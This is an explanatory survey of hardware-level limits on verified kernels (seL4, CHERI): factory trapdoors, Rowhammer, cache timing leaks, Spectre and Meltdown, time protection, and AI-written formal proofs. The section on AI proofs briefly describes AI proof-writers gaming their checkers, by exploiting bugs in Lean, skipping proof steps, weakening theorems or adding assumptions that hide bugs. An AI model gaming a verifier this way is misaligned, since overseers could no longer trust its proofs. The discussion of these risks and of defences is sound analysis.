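One proposed defense against tampering at the factory is to run the processor on an FPGA and randomize its layout for each device. An FPGA consists of generic blocks, so its manufacturer couldn't know which ones would check bounds, for example. A small malicious change would affect a different part of the processor in each device and would rarely help an attacker. A change big enough to compromise most devices would be visible under an electron microscope.

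Peterson and colleagues estimate that this would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten. They think it could not be adopted, because they consider even a security mechanism that slows software by 3% very unlikely to spread widely. Morello's measured slowdown of 5.7% would be too much by that standard. But a system doesn't need to run all of its software on such hardware. In the HACMS vehicles, a small encryption component held the secret keys, and a component like that might still be usable at a tenth of its usual speed.

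Inspection has a cost of its own, since examining a chip's internal layers generally destroys it. Buyers can therefore inspect only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips have a trapdoor and the buyer inspects *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips contain a trapdoor, a buyer who inspects 100 has a 37% chance of finding none, and inspecting 300 reduces this to 5%. So inspection works well against a widespread trapdoor, but poorly against a factory that alters a few chips meant for one customer.

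Another option is to buy processors from several suppliers, run the same program on each, and act only on results that a majority agree on. A single corrupt supplier then can't change the outcome. This takes at least three times the hardware, plus a trusted component to compare the results, which can be very simple. The suppliers also have to be independent, but many chip companies use the same few factories. Redundancy does little for confidentiality, because each processor has a copy of the secrets and any one could leak them.

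Blockchains such as Ethereum, in which a large network of computers runs the same programs and agrees on the results, are an extreme form of redundancy. A large majority of participants would have to break the rules in public to falsify a result. Peterson and colleagues estimate that Ethereum is at least 10,000 times slower than the FPGA approach, which makes it at least 100,000 times slower than an ordinary chip. The programs can still have bugs. Attackers took $60 million worth of currency through a flaw in an Ethereum program called The DAO, although the network itself worked correctly.

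### Can a digital boundary be perfect?

The boundary between the driver and the key store consists partly of electric charges in memory cells, and changing one of them can be enough to open it. Duettmann and her co-authors contrast walls, which a strong enough force can always break, with digital boundaries, which they claim can be perfect. That claim is false for real machines.

The best defense of the claim is that proofs reduce what people have to guard. Without a proof, anyone who relies on seL4 has to trust about 10,000 lines of C as well as the assembly, the boot code, the devices and the chip. The proof removes the C from this list and adds very little. seL4's developers argue that examining their assumptions is much easier than examining a large software system on the same hardware. The physical weaknesses are no reason to prefer an unverified kernel, because it has all of them too.

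Bits are also easier to protect than walls. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of a bit and goes by the majority. If each copy flips independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. Tripling the material makes the bit more than 300,000 times as reliable, far more than a builder gains by making a wall three times as thick.

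This calculation requires the flips to be independent, and an attacker can make sure they aren't. Redundancy therefore protects much less well against deliberate attacks than against cosmic rays, because someone who can flip a chosen bit may be able to flip its copies as well, and a factory can put the same trapdoor in every chip.

Peterson and colleagues argue that formal security doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. That is true of the theorems, since no sequence of system calls violates integrity. But Peterson and colleagues also write that seL4's security rests on "counterfactual assumptions", such as an accurate model of the hardware, and a more intelligent attacker will be better at finding ways to make those assumptions fail. Rowhammer attacks, which researchers described five years after seL4's developers finished the original proof, don't depend on a mistake in the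 proof.

Duettmann and her co-authors emphasize the attacker's cost per victim. By that measure, the proofs achieve a lot against attackers who have to disturb a chip physically, because these attackers need access to each device. The proofs achieve less against Rowhammer, because software can search for the vulnerable bits even though they differ from one memory chip to the next. A factory trapdoor costs the attacker as little per victim as malware does.

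The claim of perfection is therefore most plausible when outsiders can only send messages to the machine and its owner has good reason to trust the chip. It is least plausible when hostile code shares memory chips with the secrets, which is the situation people use seL4 and CHERI to make safe.

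## Leaks through timing and speculative execution

Hostile code that shares a processor with secrets may be able to learn them by timing its own work, even on a chip that does exactly what its ISA requires. seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't rule this out, because the approach behind seL4's verification "has no concept of time", according to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019).

seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, but the seL4 Foundation says, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model. The foundation considers this normal, since proofs about information flow can never be absolute. A designer who knows about the gap can look for another defense. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues,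 2023), seL4's developers at first thought it infeasible to prove the absence of timing channels.

### How a shared cache leaks a secret

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. For example, a core that the driver and the key store use in turn might have a cache with only two slots. The driver's data fills both slots. Then the key store looks up one of two table entries, depending on one bit of a key. The entry replaces the driver's data in the first slot if the bit is 0, or in the second slot if it is 1. When the driver next reads its own data, one of the two reads is slow, perhaps 100 clock cycles instead of 5, and which one is slow reveals the key bit.

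The driver accessed only its own memory and got the right values. In two runs with different keys, its registers and memory were identical, as the theorem requires, and only the clock readings differed.

Real caches are much larger and noisier, but such leaks are practical. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) reproduced an attack in which a program on one core tracked the cache use of a decryption program on another core, where the pattern of use depended on the secret key. Other parts of a processor can leak in the same way, including the TLB, the branch predictor, and the prefetcher, which loads data before a program asks for it. A malicious program that already has a secret can also leak it deliberately by varying its cache use.

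### Meltdown and Spectre

A processor often can't determine which instructions come next until data arrives from memory. Fast processors predict the next instructions and run them while they wait, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and continues from the right place, but data that the discarded instructions brought into the cache may stay there.

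In 2018, researchers published two families of attacks that use these traces. In Meltdown, a program tries to read memory that the page tables forbid. The processor raises a fault, but on affected chips later instructions could use the forbidden value before the fault took effect and leave a trace of it in the cache. In Spectre, the attacker influences the processor's guesses so that a victim program briefly runs instructions it should have skipped, for example those after a failed bounds check. The victim is allowed to read its own secrets, so page tables don't prevent it from unintentionally leaking them.

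The affected chips met their ISA definitions, which specify only the final results of instructions. Fuchs (2025), in *Toward transient-execution attack mitigations on CHERI*, attributes Meltdown to the lack of any rule limiting speculation. Many fast processors never had Meltdown, and newer ones avoid it without losing speed. Spectre is harder to remove because fast processors depend on speculation.

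Neither discovery undermined integrity. Discarded instructions don't change memory or registers as software sees them, so the driver still can't overwrite a key. The seL4 Foundation therefore lists this assumption only for confidentiality, not for integrity or functional correctness. But an attacker who had learned the keys in the HACMS helicopter this way could have sent commands that its encryption component would accept, without violating seL4's integrity theorem.

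### Time protection

Ge and colleagues argued that an operating system should protect time as it already protects memory, and built an experimental version of seL4 that does so. Their principle is that two domains should never share hardware state that affects timing. The kernel either divides that state between them or erases it before switching from one to the other.

It divides the larger caches by "coloring" memory. A page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that compete for the same part have the same color. For a cache of size *S* with *w* places for each group of competing addresses, and pages of size *P*, the number of colors is

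*S*/(*wP*).

The tested Intel processor had a 256 KB level-2 cache with *w* = 8 and 4 KB pages, which gives eight colors. The kernel can give four to the driver and four to the key store, so neither can push out the other's data. The 32 KB level-1 data cache has the same *w* and page size, which gives only one color, so the kernel can't divide it and has to erase it at each switch. It also erases the TLB and the branch predictors.

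The kernel's memory must be colored too, because different system calls use different parts of the kernel's code and leave different traces in the cache. Each domain therefore gets its own copy of the kernel. Programs supply the memory for seL4's kernel objects, so coloring the programs' memory also colors most of the kernel's data.

Erasing a cache can itself leak information, because the processor takes longer when the previous domain has changed a lot of data that must be written back to memory. The kernel therefore pads every domain switch to the worst-case time, which Ge and colleagues set at about 60 microseconds. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other domains, because a program could otherwise signal another domain by setting a timer to interrupt it.

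### What the measurements found

Ge and colleagues tested the design by writing programs that deliberately sent data through each channel. They measured how much a receiver could learn from each input, in thousandths of a bit. They then shuffled the measurements at random and recalculated the leakage to find out how much would appear from noise alone. A result above that noise level indicates a real leak.

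| Shared part | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, level-1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Intel, level-2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, level-1 data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, level-2 cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Most of the leaks became indistinguishable from noise, though some of the Arm tests were noisy enough to hide a small leak. Intel's level-2 cache clearly still leaked. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, since turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4, still slightly above that test's threshold of 4.1. Their conclusion that the mechanisms close "all studied timing channels" is therefore too strong for the Intel chip.

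Even a leak as small as 50.5 thousandths of a bit per input adds up. In another test, the sender transmitted one input every two milliseconds. At that rate, the leak would amount to about 25 bits per second, and a malicious program could send out a 256-bit key in about ten seconds.

Time protection had little effect on speed. Most test programs ran less than 2% slower on Intel and less than 1% slower on Arm when they had only half the cache colors. The worst slowdown on Arm was 6.5%, which fell to 2.5% with three quarters of the colors. Padding added less than 1%. Some programs ran faster alongside an attacker, because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. Message passing on the Arm chip slowed more, by about 14%, because the kernel could no longer map its own memory as efficiently.

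Erasing every cache at each switch reduced the Intel leak further, to below the noise threshold, but increased the time per switch from 30 to 271 microseconds. It also can't protect domains that share a cache while running on different cores.

### Hardware that can forget

The Intel chip had no usable instruction for clearing only its level-1 caches, so the kernel had to push out their contents by reading and jumping through a block of memory as large as the cache. This workaround relied on undocumented details of the chip and took about 26 microseconds. Ge and colleagues estimate that proper instructions would take less than one microsecond. The kernel also had no way to reset the prefetcher.

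RISC-V's open designs let researchers add what was missing. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed an instruction called fence.t, which is meant to make the timing of whatever runs next independent of what ran before. In that version, the operating system chose which parts of the core to erase. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) compared three versions of fence.t on CVA6, an open-source processor, running an experimental version of seL4. The simplest version, which erases everything in the core that the ISA doesn't define, was the most effective and slowed programs by about 2%.

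CVA6 runs instructions in order, while faster processors reorder them and hold much more hidden state. *fence.t.s* (2024) adapted the instruction to one of these faster processors, OpenC910, and closed every channel it tested, with an overhead of about 1%. This is good evidence that processors could support time protection with little overhead. But it comes from modified research designs, and the tests cover only the channels that someone thought to measure.

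### How far the proof has got

A proof is difficult because nobody knows exactly which memory accesses a processor will make, or in what order. Compilers and processors both reorder them, and manufacturers don't publish the rules their caches follow. seL4's original confidentiality proof dealt with uncertainty by removing observable choices from the specification, but here the hardware determines the choices.

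Buckley and colleagues avoid having to predict the order. Let *T* be the set of physical addresses that the kernel might touch while it works for domain *d*, and let *P_d* be the memory in *d*'s colors. They require that at every step

*T* ⊆ *P_d*.

Any sequence of accesses within *T* then affects only *d*'s share of the colored caches, so the proof can cover all such sequences at once. *T* may include addresses that the kernel never touches, as long as they belong to *d*.

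An Isabelle proof shows that if a system satisfies this condition, switches domains correctly, and has a suitable confidentiality proof, confidentiality also holds in a larger model that includes caches and a clock. The theorem assumes that the hardware behaves as the model requires.

This has not yet been proved for seL4's code. When the model records *T*, even reading memory changes the model's state, which broke hundreds of existing lemmas. In October 2023 the researchers were still repairing the proofs and had made no significant progress on the refinement proofs. In April 2025 Heiser still listed confinement that includes timing as work for the next three years.

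The theorem also assumes a single core and domains that never communicate, so it wouldn't cover the driver, key store and logger. When the driver notifies the logger, the kernel has to write to the logger's memory, and the time this takes depends on what the logger has in the cache. Information can therefore flow from the logger to the driver, although the policy allows only the opposite direction. Buckley and colleagues expect a fix to need a new kind of notification.

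The proof, though unfinished, exposed a mistake in the 2018 design, which loaded the remaining shared kernel data into the cache before each switch to put the cache in a predictable state. Buckley and colleagues realized that ordinary reads can't guarantee this unless the chip's rules for replacing cached data are known. They now think that seL4's domain scheduler avoids the problem, because the kernel always accesses that data in the same order.

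### Speculation on CHERI processors

CHERI should help against some forms of Spectre. An ordinary program checks an array's bounds with a branch, which the processor can mispredict. CHERI hardware can check a capability's bounds before every access, including speculative ones. But the monotonicity proofs don't cover speculation, so a chip can satisfy them and still use a forged capability for a few cycles.

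Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Safe Speculation for CHERI* (2024) that this could happen on CHERI-Toooba, a research processor that reorders instructions. When an instruction tried to build a capability without the authority to do so, the processor passed on the result one cycle before it finished checking. The researchers used this flaw to read a secret from another protected part of the same program, at about 1.4 bytes per second and without errors. They expect a much faster leak on a commercial chip, since CHERI-Toooba runs on an FPGA.

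The proposed Capability Speculation Contract allows a processor to speculatively access only memory that the capabilities in Reach(*s*) allow. Here *s* is the state left by the instructions that are certain to complete, and Reach is the notation from the monotonicity proofs. The contract does not restrict speculation within that limit.

CHERI-Toooba broke the rule in two ways, and each needed its own repair:

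- For forged capabilities, the processor now clears the tag as part of computing the result, so later instructions never receive a valid forgery. This didn't slow the processor down. The draft CHERI standard for RISC-V has adopted the change, and Morello's ISA already worked this way for unrelated reasons.
- When it predicted a jump, CHERI-Toooba also predicted the bounds of the code it would run, so speculation could stray into another compartment. It now assumes that the bounds stay the same, and starts again if they don't. This slowed a standard set of programs by 3.43% on average but made the processor's circuits smaller.

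Random testing found no further violations, though the researchers say their tests might have missed some.

The evidence for Morello is more limited. In *Transient-execution attacks on the CHERI Morello platform*, Henes, Muench and colleagues report preliminary tests of two Spectre variants. Speculation leaked a secret when a pointer's bounds included it, but not when the researchers narrowed the bounds to exclude it. Attempts to widen the bounds during speculation failed. The variant that misdirects jumps also worked, since CHERI mainly controls memory access and not the processor's predictions about where execution will go next. The researchers had not yet tested Meltdown.

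Henes and colleagues suspect that Morello predicts complete capabilities for jumps, as CHERI-Toooba did. Fuchs and colleagues instead describe Morello as waiting for the correct bounds before code can use them to access data. They measured the overhead of waiting at 10.7%, three times that of their own repair, and waiting still lets the processor run code at the wrong address. Both accounts imply that Morello only partly enforces the contract. Arm hadn't designed Morello to resist such attacks.

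Fuchs's thesis proposes similar rules for processors in general. One requires every speculative access to obey the page tables, which would rule out Meltdown. Another lets a processor predict an indirect jump only to places where the same compartment has actually jumped before. Enforcing the branch rules slowed CHERI-Toooba by 1.8% on average. The rules are still written in prose, so nobody can yet prove anything from them. Fuchs describes the overall problem as "not yet fully solved".

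### Secrets that a program is allowed to read

The Capability Speculation Contract stops a compartment from reaching other compartments' secrets, but it doesn't stop the key store from leaking its own keys, which it is allowed to read. Cryptographers deal with this by writing constant-time code, in which secrets never determine a branch or a memory address. Speculation can defeat this protection by running instructions in an order the programmer never intended.

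Nyman and Asokan (2025) presented BLACKOUT, a version of CHERI-Toooba in which programs can mark a capability as "blinded". The processor then treats data accessed through that capability as secret, tracks everything computed from it, and prevents any of it from influencing a branch or an address. But programs keep secret and public data together on the stack, and the ordinary stack capability covers both. The compiler avoids using that capability to read secrets, but the processor may still do so during speculation, and it then doesn't treat the data as secret. *SCHERI* (Song, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such leaks on BLACKOUT's prototype.

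Their own design, SCHERI, reverses the default by treating anything from the stack as secret unless it is marked public. They proved that constant-time programs stay constant-time under speculation on this design, but the proof covers a mathematical model of a processor, not a chip.

### What a hardware contract for time would need

To prove that secrets don't leak through timing, programmers would need to know what each instruction's timing can depend on, which an ISA doesn't specify. The contract doesn't have to give exact times, which would prevent manufacturers from making faster chips. Let *m* and *m′* be two possible hidden states of the hardware, and write *m* ~_d_ *m′* if they agree on everything that domain *d* is allowed to observe. Slightly simplified, the main requirement for any operation *a* by *d* is:

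if *m* ~_d_ *m′*, then time(*a*, *m*) = time(*a*, *m′*).

The states after the operation must agree in the same way. This has the same form as seL4's confidentiality theorem, with the clock included. To make it true, Buckley and colleagues need several more specific promises from the hardware:

- Software can erase or divide every hidden state that affects timing.
- Erasing always leaves the same state behind and has a known maximum duration.
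- The time to reach an address in a shared cache depends only on addresses that compete for the same space.
- The kernel can wait until an exact moment before it hands over the processor.

Someone also has to check that the chip provides these guarantees. This applies even to small processors such as CHERIoT-Ibex, in which Duque Antón and colleagues found a timing leak. *Granite* (2026) describes a method that proves timing security for individual circuits, combines the results into a guarantee at the level of the ISA, and connects that guarantee to proofs about software. The paper says this is the first method to do so. Most of its techniques come from ordinary refinement proofs, which suggests that seL4's developers wouldn't have to start from scratch.

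Multicore chips would need one more guarantee from the hardware, because the cores share the connection to memory even when each runs its own copy of seL4. A program can signal to another core by using more or less of that connection. Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that all cores work for the same domain at any one time. Intel offers a way to limit each core's share of the connection, but the limits are only approximate, so they can't close the channel.

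## Using AI to write the proofs

Several gaps in seL4's guarantees, such as the missing security theorems for the MCS version, will remain until somebody writes more long proofs, and the original proof took about 20 person-years. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write such proofs. Nobody has to trust the LLM, because a proof assistant checks every step, whoever wrote it. If a step is invalid, the proof assistant rejects it and the LLM has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proofs one of the best uses for LLMs.

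A wrong proof gets through only if the checker has a bug or the theorem isn't the one people wanted. Both are bigger worries when the author is an AI system. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when a new Lean proof appears, people now discuss whether an LLM might have exploited a bug in Lean's core. Human authors have little reason to hunt for such a bug, but a system trained to get proofs accepted might find one by trial and error. A second, independent checker would make such a bug much harder to exploit.

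An author can also cheat without exploiting a bug. Rocq has a command that skips a proof step, and an author who can edit the theorem can replace it with an easier one. Developers of proof-writing systems therefore ban such commands and prevent the AI from changing the theorem.

### Attempt, failure and repair

*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how an AI agent finds a proof. A C program working through an array has reached position *i*. The agent starts with two facts: every element before position *i* fits in a signed 32-bit integer, and so does element *i*. It has to prove the same for element *j*, where *j* ≤ *i*.

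The agent first applied the fact about earlier elements to *j*. Rocq accepted this step but left a new goal, *j* < *i*, which the agent couldn't prove because *j* might equal *i*. The agent went back and split the proof into two cases, *j* < *i* and *j* = *i*. The first case now worked. The second initially failed because the known fact had the form *x* < 2,147,483,648 and the goal had the form *x* ≤ 2,147,483,647. The agent looked up the definition, recognized that these conditions are the same for whole numbers, and finished the proof with Rocq's arithmetic procedure.

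Afonso and colleagues tested their system on 280 lemmas about C programs, including Linux kernel code. In its best configuration, the system proved 60% of them, at about half the cost of the best earlier system, which proved 47%. Some of the remaining lemmas may not be provable.

A proof attempt can also fail because the program is wrong. The one-line division program would fail this way because its divisor can be zero. An agent could fix the program by adding a check, or it could add an assumption to the theorem that both numbers are positive, which lets the proof succeed but leaves the bug in place. The assumption is fine if the rest of the software guarantees that both numbers are positive, but the proof assistant can't determine whether people would have accepted the assumption.

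### Tests on seL4's own theorems

Two studies from early 2026 tested LLMs on theorems that people had already proved about seL4. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a method called AutoReal in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They trained a small model with seven billion parameters on about 200,000 steps from seL4's proofs, each with an explanation of what it achieves. The model receives a theorem with relevant definitions and lemmas, then writes the whole proof without feedback from Isabelle.

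The model proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from files that seL4's developers designate as important. GPT-4 had the best earlier result, 27.06%, but on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the improvement can only be measured roughly. The model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three cryptography projects. It is small enough to run on a company's own computers, so organizations that can't send their code to an AI provider can use it.

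The other study, He, Li and colleagues' *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), builds proofs one step at a time:

1. A small LLM suggests several possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. If it rejects a step, a program tries to repair the step, for instance by substituting a lemma with a similar name.
3. Other tools look for counterexamples to whatever remains to be proved, and the system abandons any line of attack that has one.
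4. The system continues from the most promising remaining state. If it runs out of ideas, it calls Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that searches the library for useful lemmas and tries to finish the proof.

This method proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. Models trained by the benchmark's creators had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8%.

He and colleagues also gave two of the best general models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, a lemma called cap_swap_valid_objs. It concerns a kernel operation that swaps the capabilities in two slots. seL4's developers state such lemmas in the form

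{*P*} *C* {*Q*},

which means that if *P* holds before the code *C* runs, then *Q* holds afterward. Here *P* includes the condition that the kernel has no dangling pointers and that each capability is valid in its new slot. *Q* is the condition that there are still no dangling pointers.

The human-written proof of the lemma takes three short steps. Both models identified the lemma as coming from seL4, but they misused a tool seL4's developers rely on for such proofs and cited lemmas that don't exist. Both still failed to prove it after several rounds of corrections based on Isabelle's error messages.

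These percentages overstate how much of the work the systems could do. People had already chosen the theorems and arranged the supporting lemmas so that each proof would be manageable. Finding the right invariants took most of the effort in the original project, and neither study tested that. seL4's proofs are also public, so the models' original training data may have included some of them, even though Zhang and colleagues kept the test theorems out of their own training data.

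*PROMISE* (2026) uses another set of 223 seL4 theorems, drawn partly from the proofs of integrity and confidentiality. It counts a proof only if Isabelle can still build the whole file that contains it.

Stronger systems have appeared since. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Traytel, who develops tools for connecting AI agents to Isabelle, gave Anthropic's AI model Claude a recent paper in financial mathematics. Three weeks later, Claude had written a complete Isabelle proof of the paper's main theorem, in over 100,000 lines. Traytel knew little about the subject and mostly encouraged Claude to keep going. Unfamiliarity with Isabelle is evidently no longer the obstacle it was for the models that failed on seL4's lemma.

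Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents produced about six billion tokens (pieces of text) in the process. The first attempts went badly because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded once they shared a map of how the theorems depended on each other. This is encouraging for kernel proofs, which also consist of thousands of connected lemmas, although the agents had a published human proof to follow, which a new kernel lacks.

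### From fuzz tests to theorems

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem, which specializes in formal verification, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs as a response to AI systems that can easily find and exploit bugs.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library, for instance as an image to decode. The fuzzer runs this program repeatedly with different inputs and detects crashes. This finds many bugs but can't cover every input.

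Claude turned these tests into theorems. For each test program, the theorem is roughly that

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (assertions are checks that programmers put in their own code). The 123 libraries had 239 fuzz-test programs in total.

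The method avoids much of the difficulty of writing specifications because someone has already decided how to call each library, and almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash.

The proofs are about compiled RISC-V machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in Rocq. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, a binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof.

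While attempting the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. Their discovery is good evidence that the theorems cover meaningful properties of the code, because a trivially true theorem wouldn't have exposed them. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof applies only to the repaired version.

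The theorems leave a lot out:

- They cover only the code that the test programs use, in the way they use it. Another program could call the same functions in a different order and still crash.
- They cover single-threaded programs only.
- They allow wrong answers. An image decoder that turned every picture black would satisfy its theorem.
- They depend on models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Most people run these libraries on Intel or Arm processors, with a different version of the standard C library, so they use different machine code.

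Claude went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. Such a proof rules out wrong answers, as seL4's functional correctness proof does.

These results complement seL4's. seL4 limits the damage after an attacker takes over a component such as the image decoder, while a no-crash theorem rules out the memory errors that make most takeovers possible. The theorem assumes that the kernel works correctly and that nothing else on the machine interferes. A designer could use both to reduce the need for CHERI to catch memory errors in that component.

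### Signal's encryption and an Intel program

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of a more demanding property. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, down to machine instructions. A program that never crashed but encrypted messages badly would fail this verification. Proving the compiled code is valuable because a coding error can make a sound cryptographic protocol insecure in practice.

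EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the binary was a small test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. It doesn't include all of Signal's library or the rest of the app. Encryption also can't protect a message from malware that reads it from the phone's screen. The proof is over three million lines of Lean according to Google DeepMind's summary, but about 6.5 million according to EconoTimes.

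The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are trying to extend proofs of binaries to the processors that most computers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a program for 64-bit x86, the design of Intel's and AMD's processors. The program uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux, and the proof covers its execution from launch to exit. Verification experts guided the AI models.

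Even a trivial program of this sort is complicated, because glibc does a lot of work before the programmer's code starts. For example, it calls a function that compares two pieces of text. In the simpler library that Anthropic used, this function has 14 instructions on RISC-V. On the processor that Zellic chose, glibc uses a hand-optimized version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

The theorem states that every run that reaches the programmer's code ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash during startup and assumes one particular processor model and a kernel that never refuses requests for memory. The project moved fast, starting in mid-September and publishing this result on October 30. But the proof mainly shows that the method can work on x86, and Zellic hasn't matched the scale of the RISC-V project.

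### A kernel proof written with AI

None of these projects verified a whole kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to verify all of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used to teach operating systems. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, close to the size of seL4 in 2009, but it was not designed for verification.

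The central theorem is that the kernel maintains its invariants in every possible execution of the machine. This implies process isolation, which here means that no ordinary program can corrupt the kernel's memory or enter the kernel except through the code meant to handle entry. It also implies that the file system stays consistent no matter when the power fails.

The proof covers much that seL4's developers have to assume or exclude, including the boot code, the assembly, TLB handling and DMA by the disk controller. It also covers eight cores running the kernel at once, whereas seL4's simulation argument treats each kernel call as a single uninterrupted step.

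Kaashoek and Zeldovich handle several cores with concurrent separation logic, in which a proof about a piece of code can use only the memory that the code owns. For example, if two cores need to change the same linked list, a lock protects it, and the core that holds the lock owns the list. That core can leave the pointers inconsistent while it works, because no other core may access the list. The proof must show that the list is consistent again by the time the core releases the lock. One proof per function then covers every way the cores' instructions can interleave.

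The agents wrote most of the proof, but the researchers devised the overall approach, were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. If both researchers worked on it full time, that is less than seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the part of the seL4 proof specific to that kernel. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

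An AI system has written most of a kernel isolation proof under close human direction, but the theorem is weaker than seL4's isolation theorems in important ways. It doesn't include noninterference, so it doesn't rule out one process learning another's secrets. xv6 also has no equivalent of seL4's policy graph. The closest result shows that unverified programs in a sandbox can modify files only through access they inherited. The proof also assumes that the cores reorder memory operations less freely than the RISC-V standard allows.

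AI has not visibly taken over maintaining seL4's proofs. Proofcraft's announcements of its 2026 results don't mention AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest using AutoReal for maintenance, but they tested it on existing theorems. A better test would be to change the kernel, break some invariants, and see how much of the proof an agent could repair. Repairing the proofs after one change to seL4's message passing took about a person-year.

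### How much proof the code needs

The table compares three of these projects. For seL4, the last column uses the ratio of instructions to lines of C in its 2013 binary check.

| Project | Main property | Lines of proof | Code covered | Lines of proof per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | The C code matches its specification | 200,000 | 7,500 lines of C | About 22 |
| Anthropic and Theorem, typical binary | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | 600,000 | 18,000 instructions | About 33 |
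| xv6 | The kernel keeps its invariants on several cores | 1.6 million | 8,725 instructions | About 183 |

The no-crash proofs are longer than seL4's relative to the code, yet they establish much less. They are longer partly because they deal with individual machine instructions, while seL4's 2009 proof stopped at C. The xv6 proof also has to deal with concurrency and devices, and *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* attributes only about 725,000 of the proof's lines to the kernel itself. Other projects on the same hardware could reuse much of the rest. AI systems also have less reason than people to keep proofs short.

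A proof's length matters little if only a computer has to read it. But people maintain seL4's proofs, and few would want to repair 1.6 million lines by hand, so anyone who adopts a proof that long will probably depend on AI to keep it up to date.

### Who checks the specification?

Critics argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part of verification becomes judging whether the model of the software and the property to be proved are right. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Claude Code had Claude model some of Anthropic's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real but deny that such an exercise shows the code is correct, since a proof applies only to the model and the stated property.

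Keles adds that errors here are especially harmful because a proof is a claim about every case. Anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the program, but outsiders have to understand a proof's definitions before they know what the proof means. People came to trust seL4's definitions slowly, as experts reviewed them and built other systems on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, and reviewers can't give all of it that sort of attention. He would rather people stopped calling software "formally verified" and named the proved properties instead.

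In the xv6 project, for example, the general theorem depends on 795 definitions, which take up 6,660 lines, almost exactly as many as the kernel. Someone who checked these definitions before trusting the theorem would have to read about as much as someone who reviewed the kernel's code. They would also have to trust RISC-V International's definition of the processor, in which the researchers found a bug.

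Supporters' most important reply is that a theorem about the whole system can make most of the intermediate specifications irrelevant. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also proved that if someone types "echo hello world" at the console, the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This claim is easy to understand, and it depends on the file system, the scheduler and the page tables all working. If the agents had written a useless specification for one of them, the final proof would have failed. People still have to trust the hardware model, and the theorem covers only a handful of commands.

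Leip points out that people have to check a processor model only once, and every proof about that processor can then use it. They can also test the model against real chips, as researchers did with the Arm model behind seL4's binary proof. Keles agrees that proofs about binaries help, since one model of the machine replaces a separate model for each programming language, but he thinks the amount people must still trust is huge.

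Some theorems already have an independent statement. A tool confirmed that the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem proves the theorem as stated in Lean's main mathematical library. The fuzz tests and the zlib standard gave Anthropic a similar independent check, because people had written them for other purposes. Most software has nothing so precise. Keles doubts that anyone could even state what it means for a user interface to be correct.

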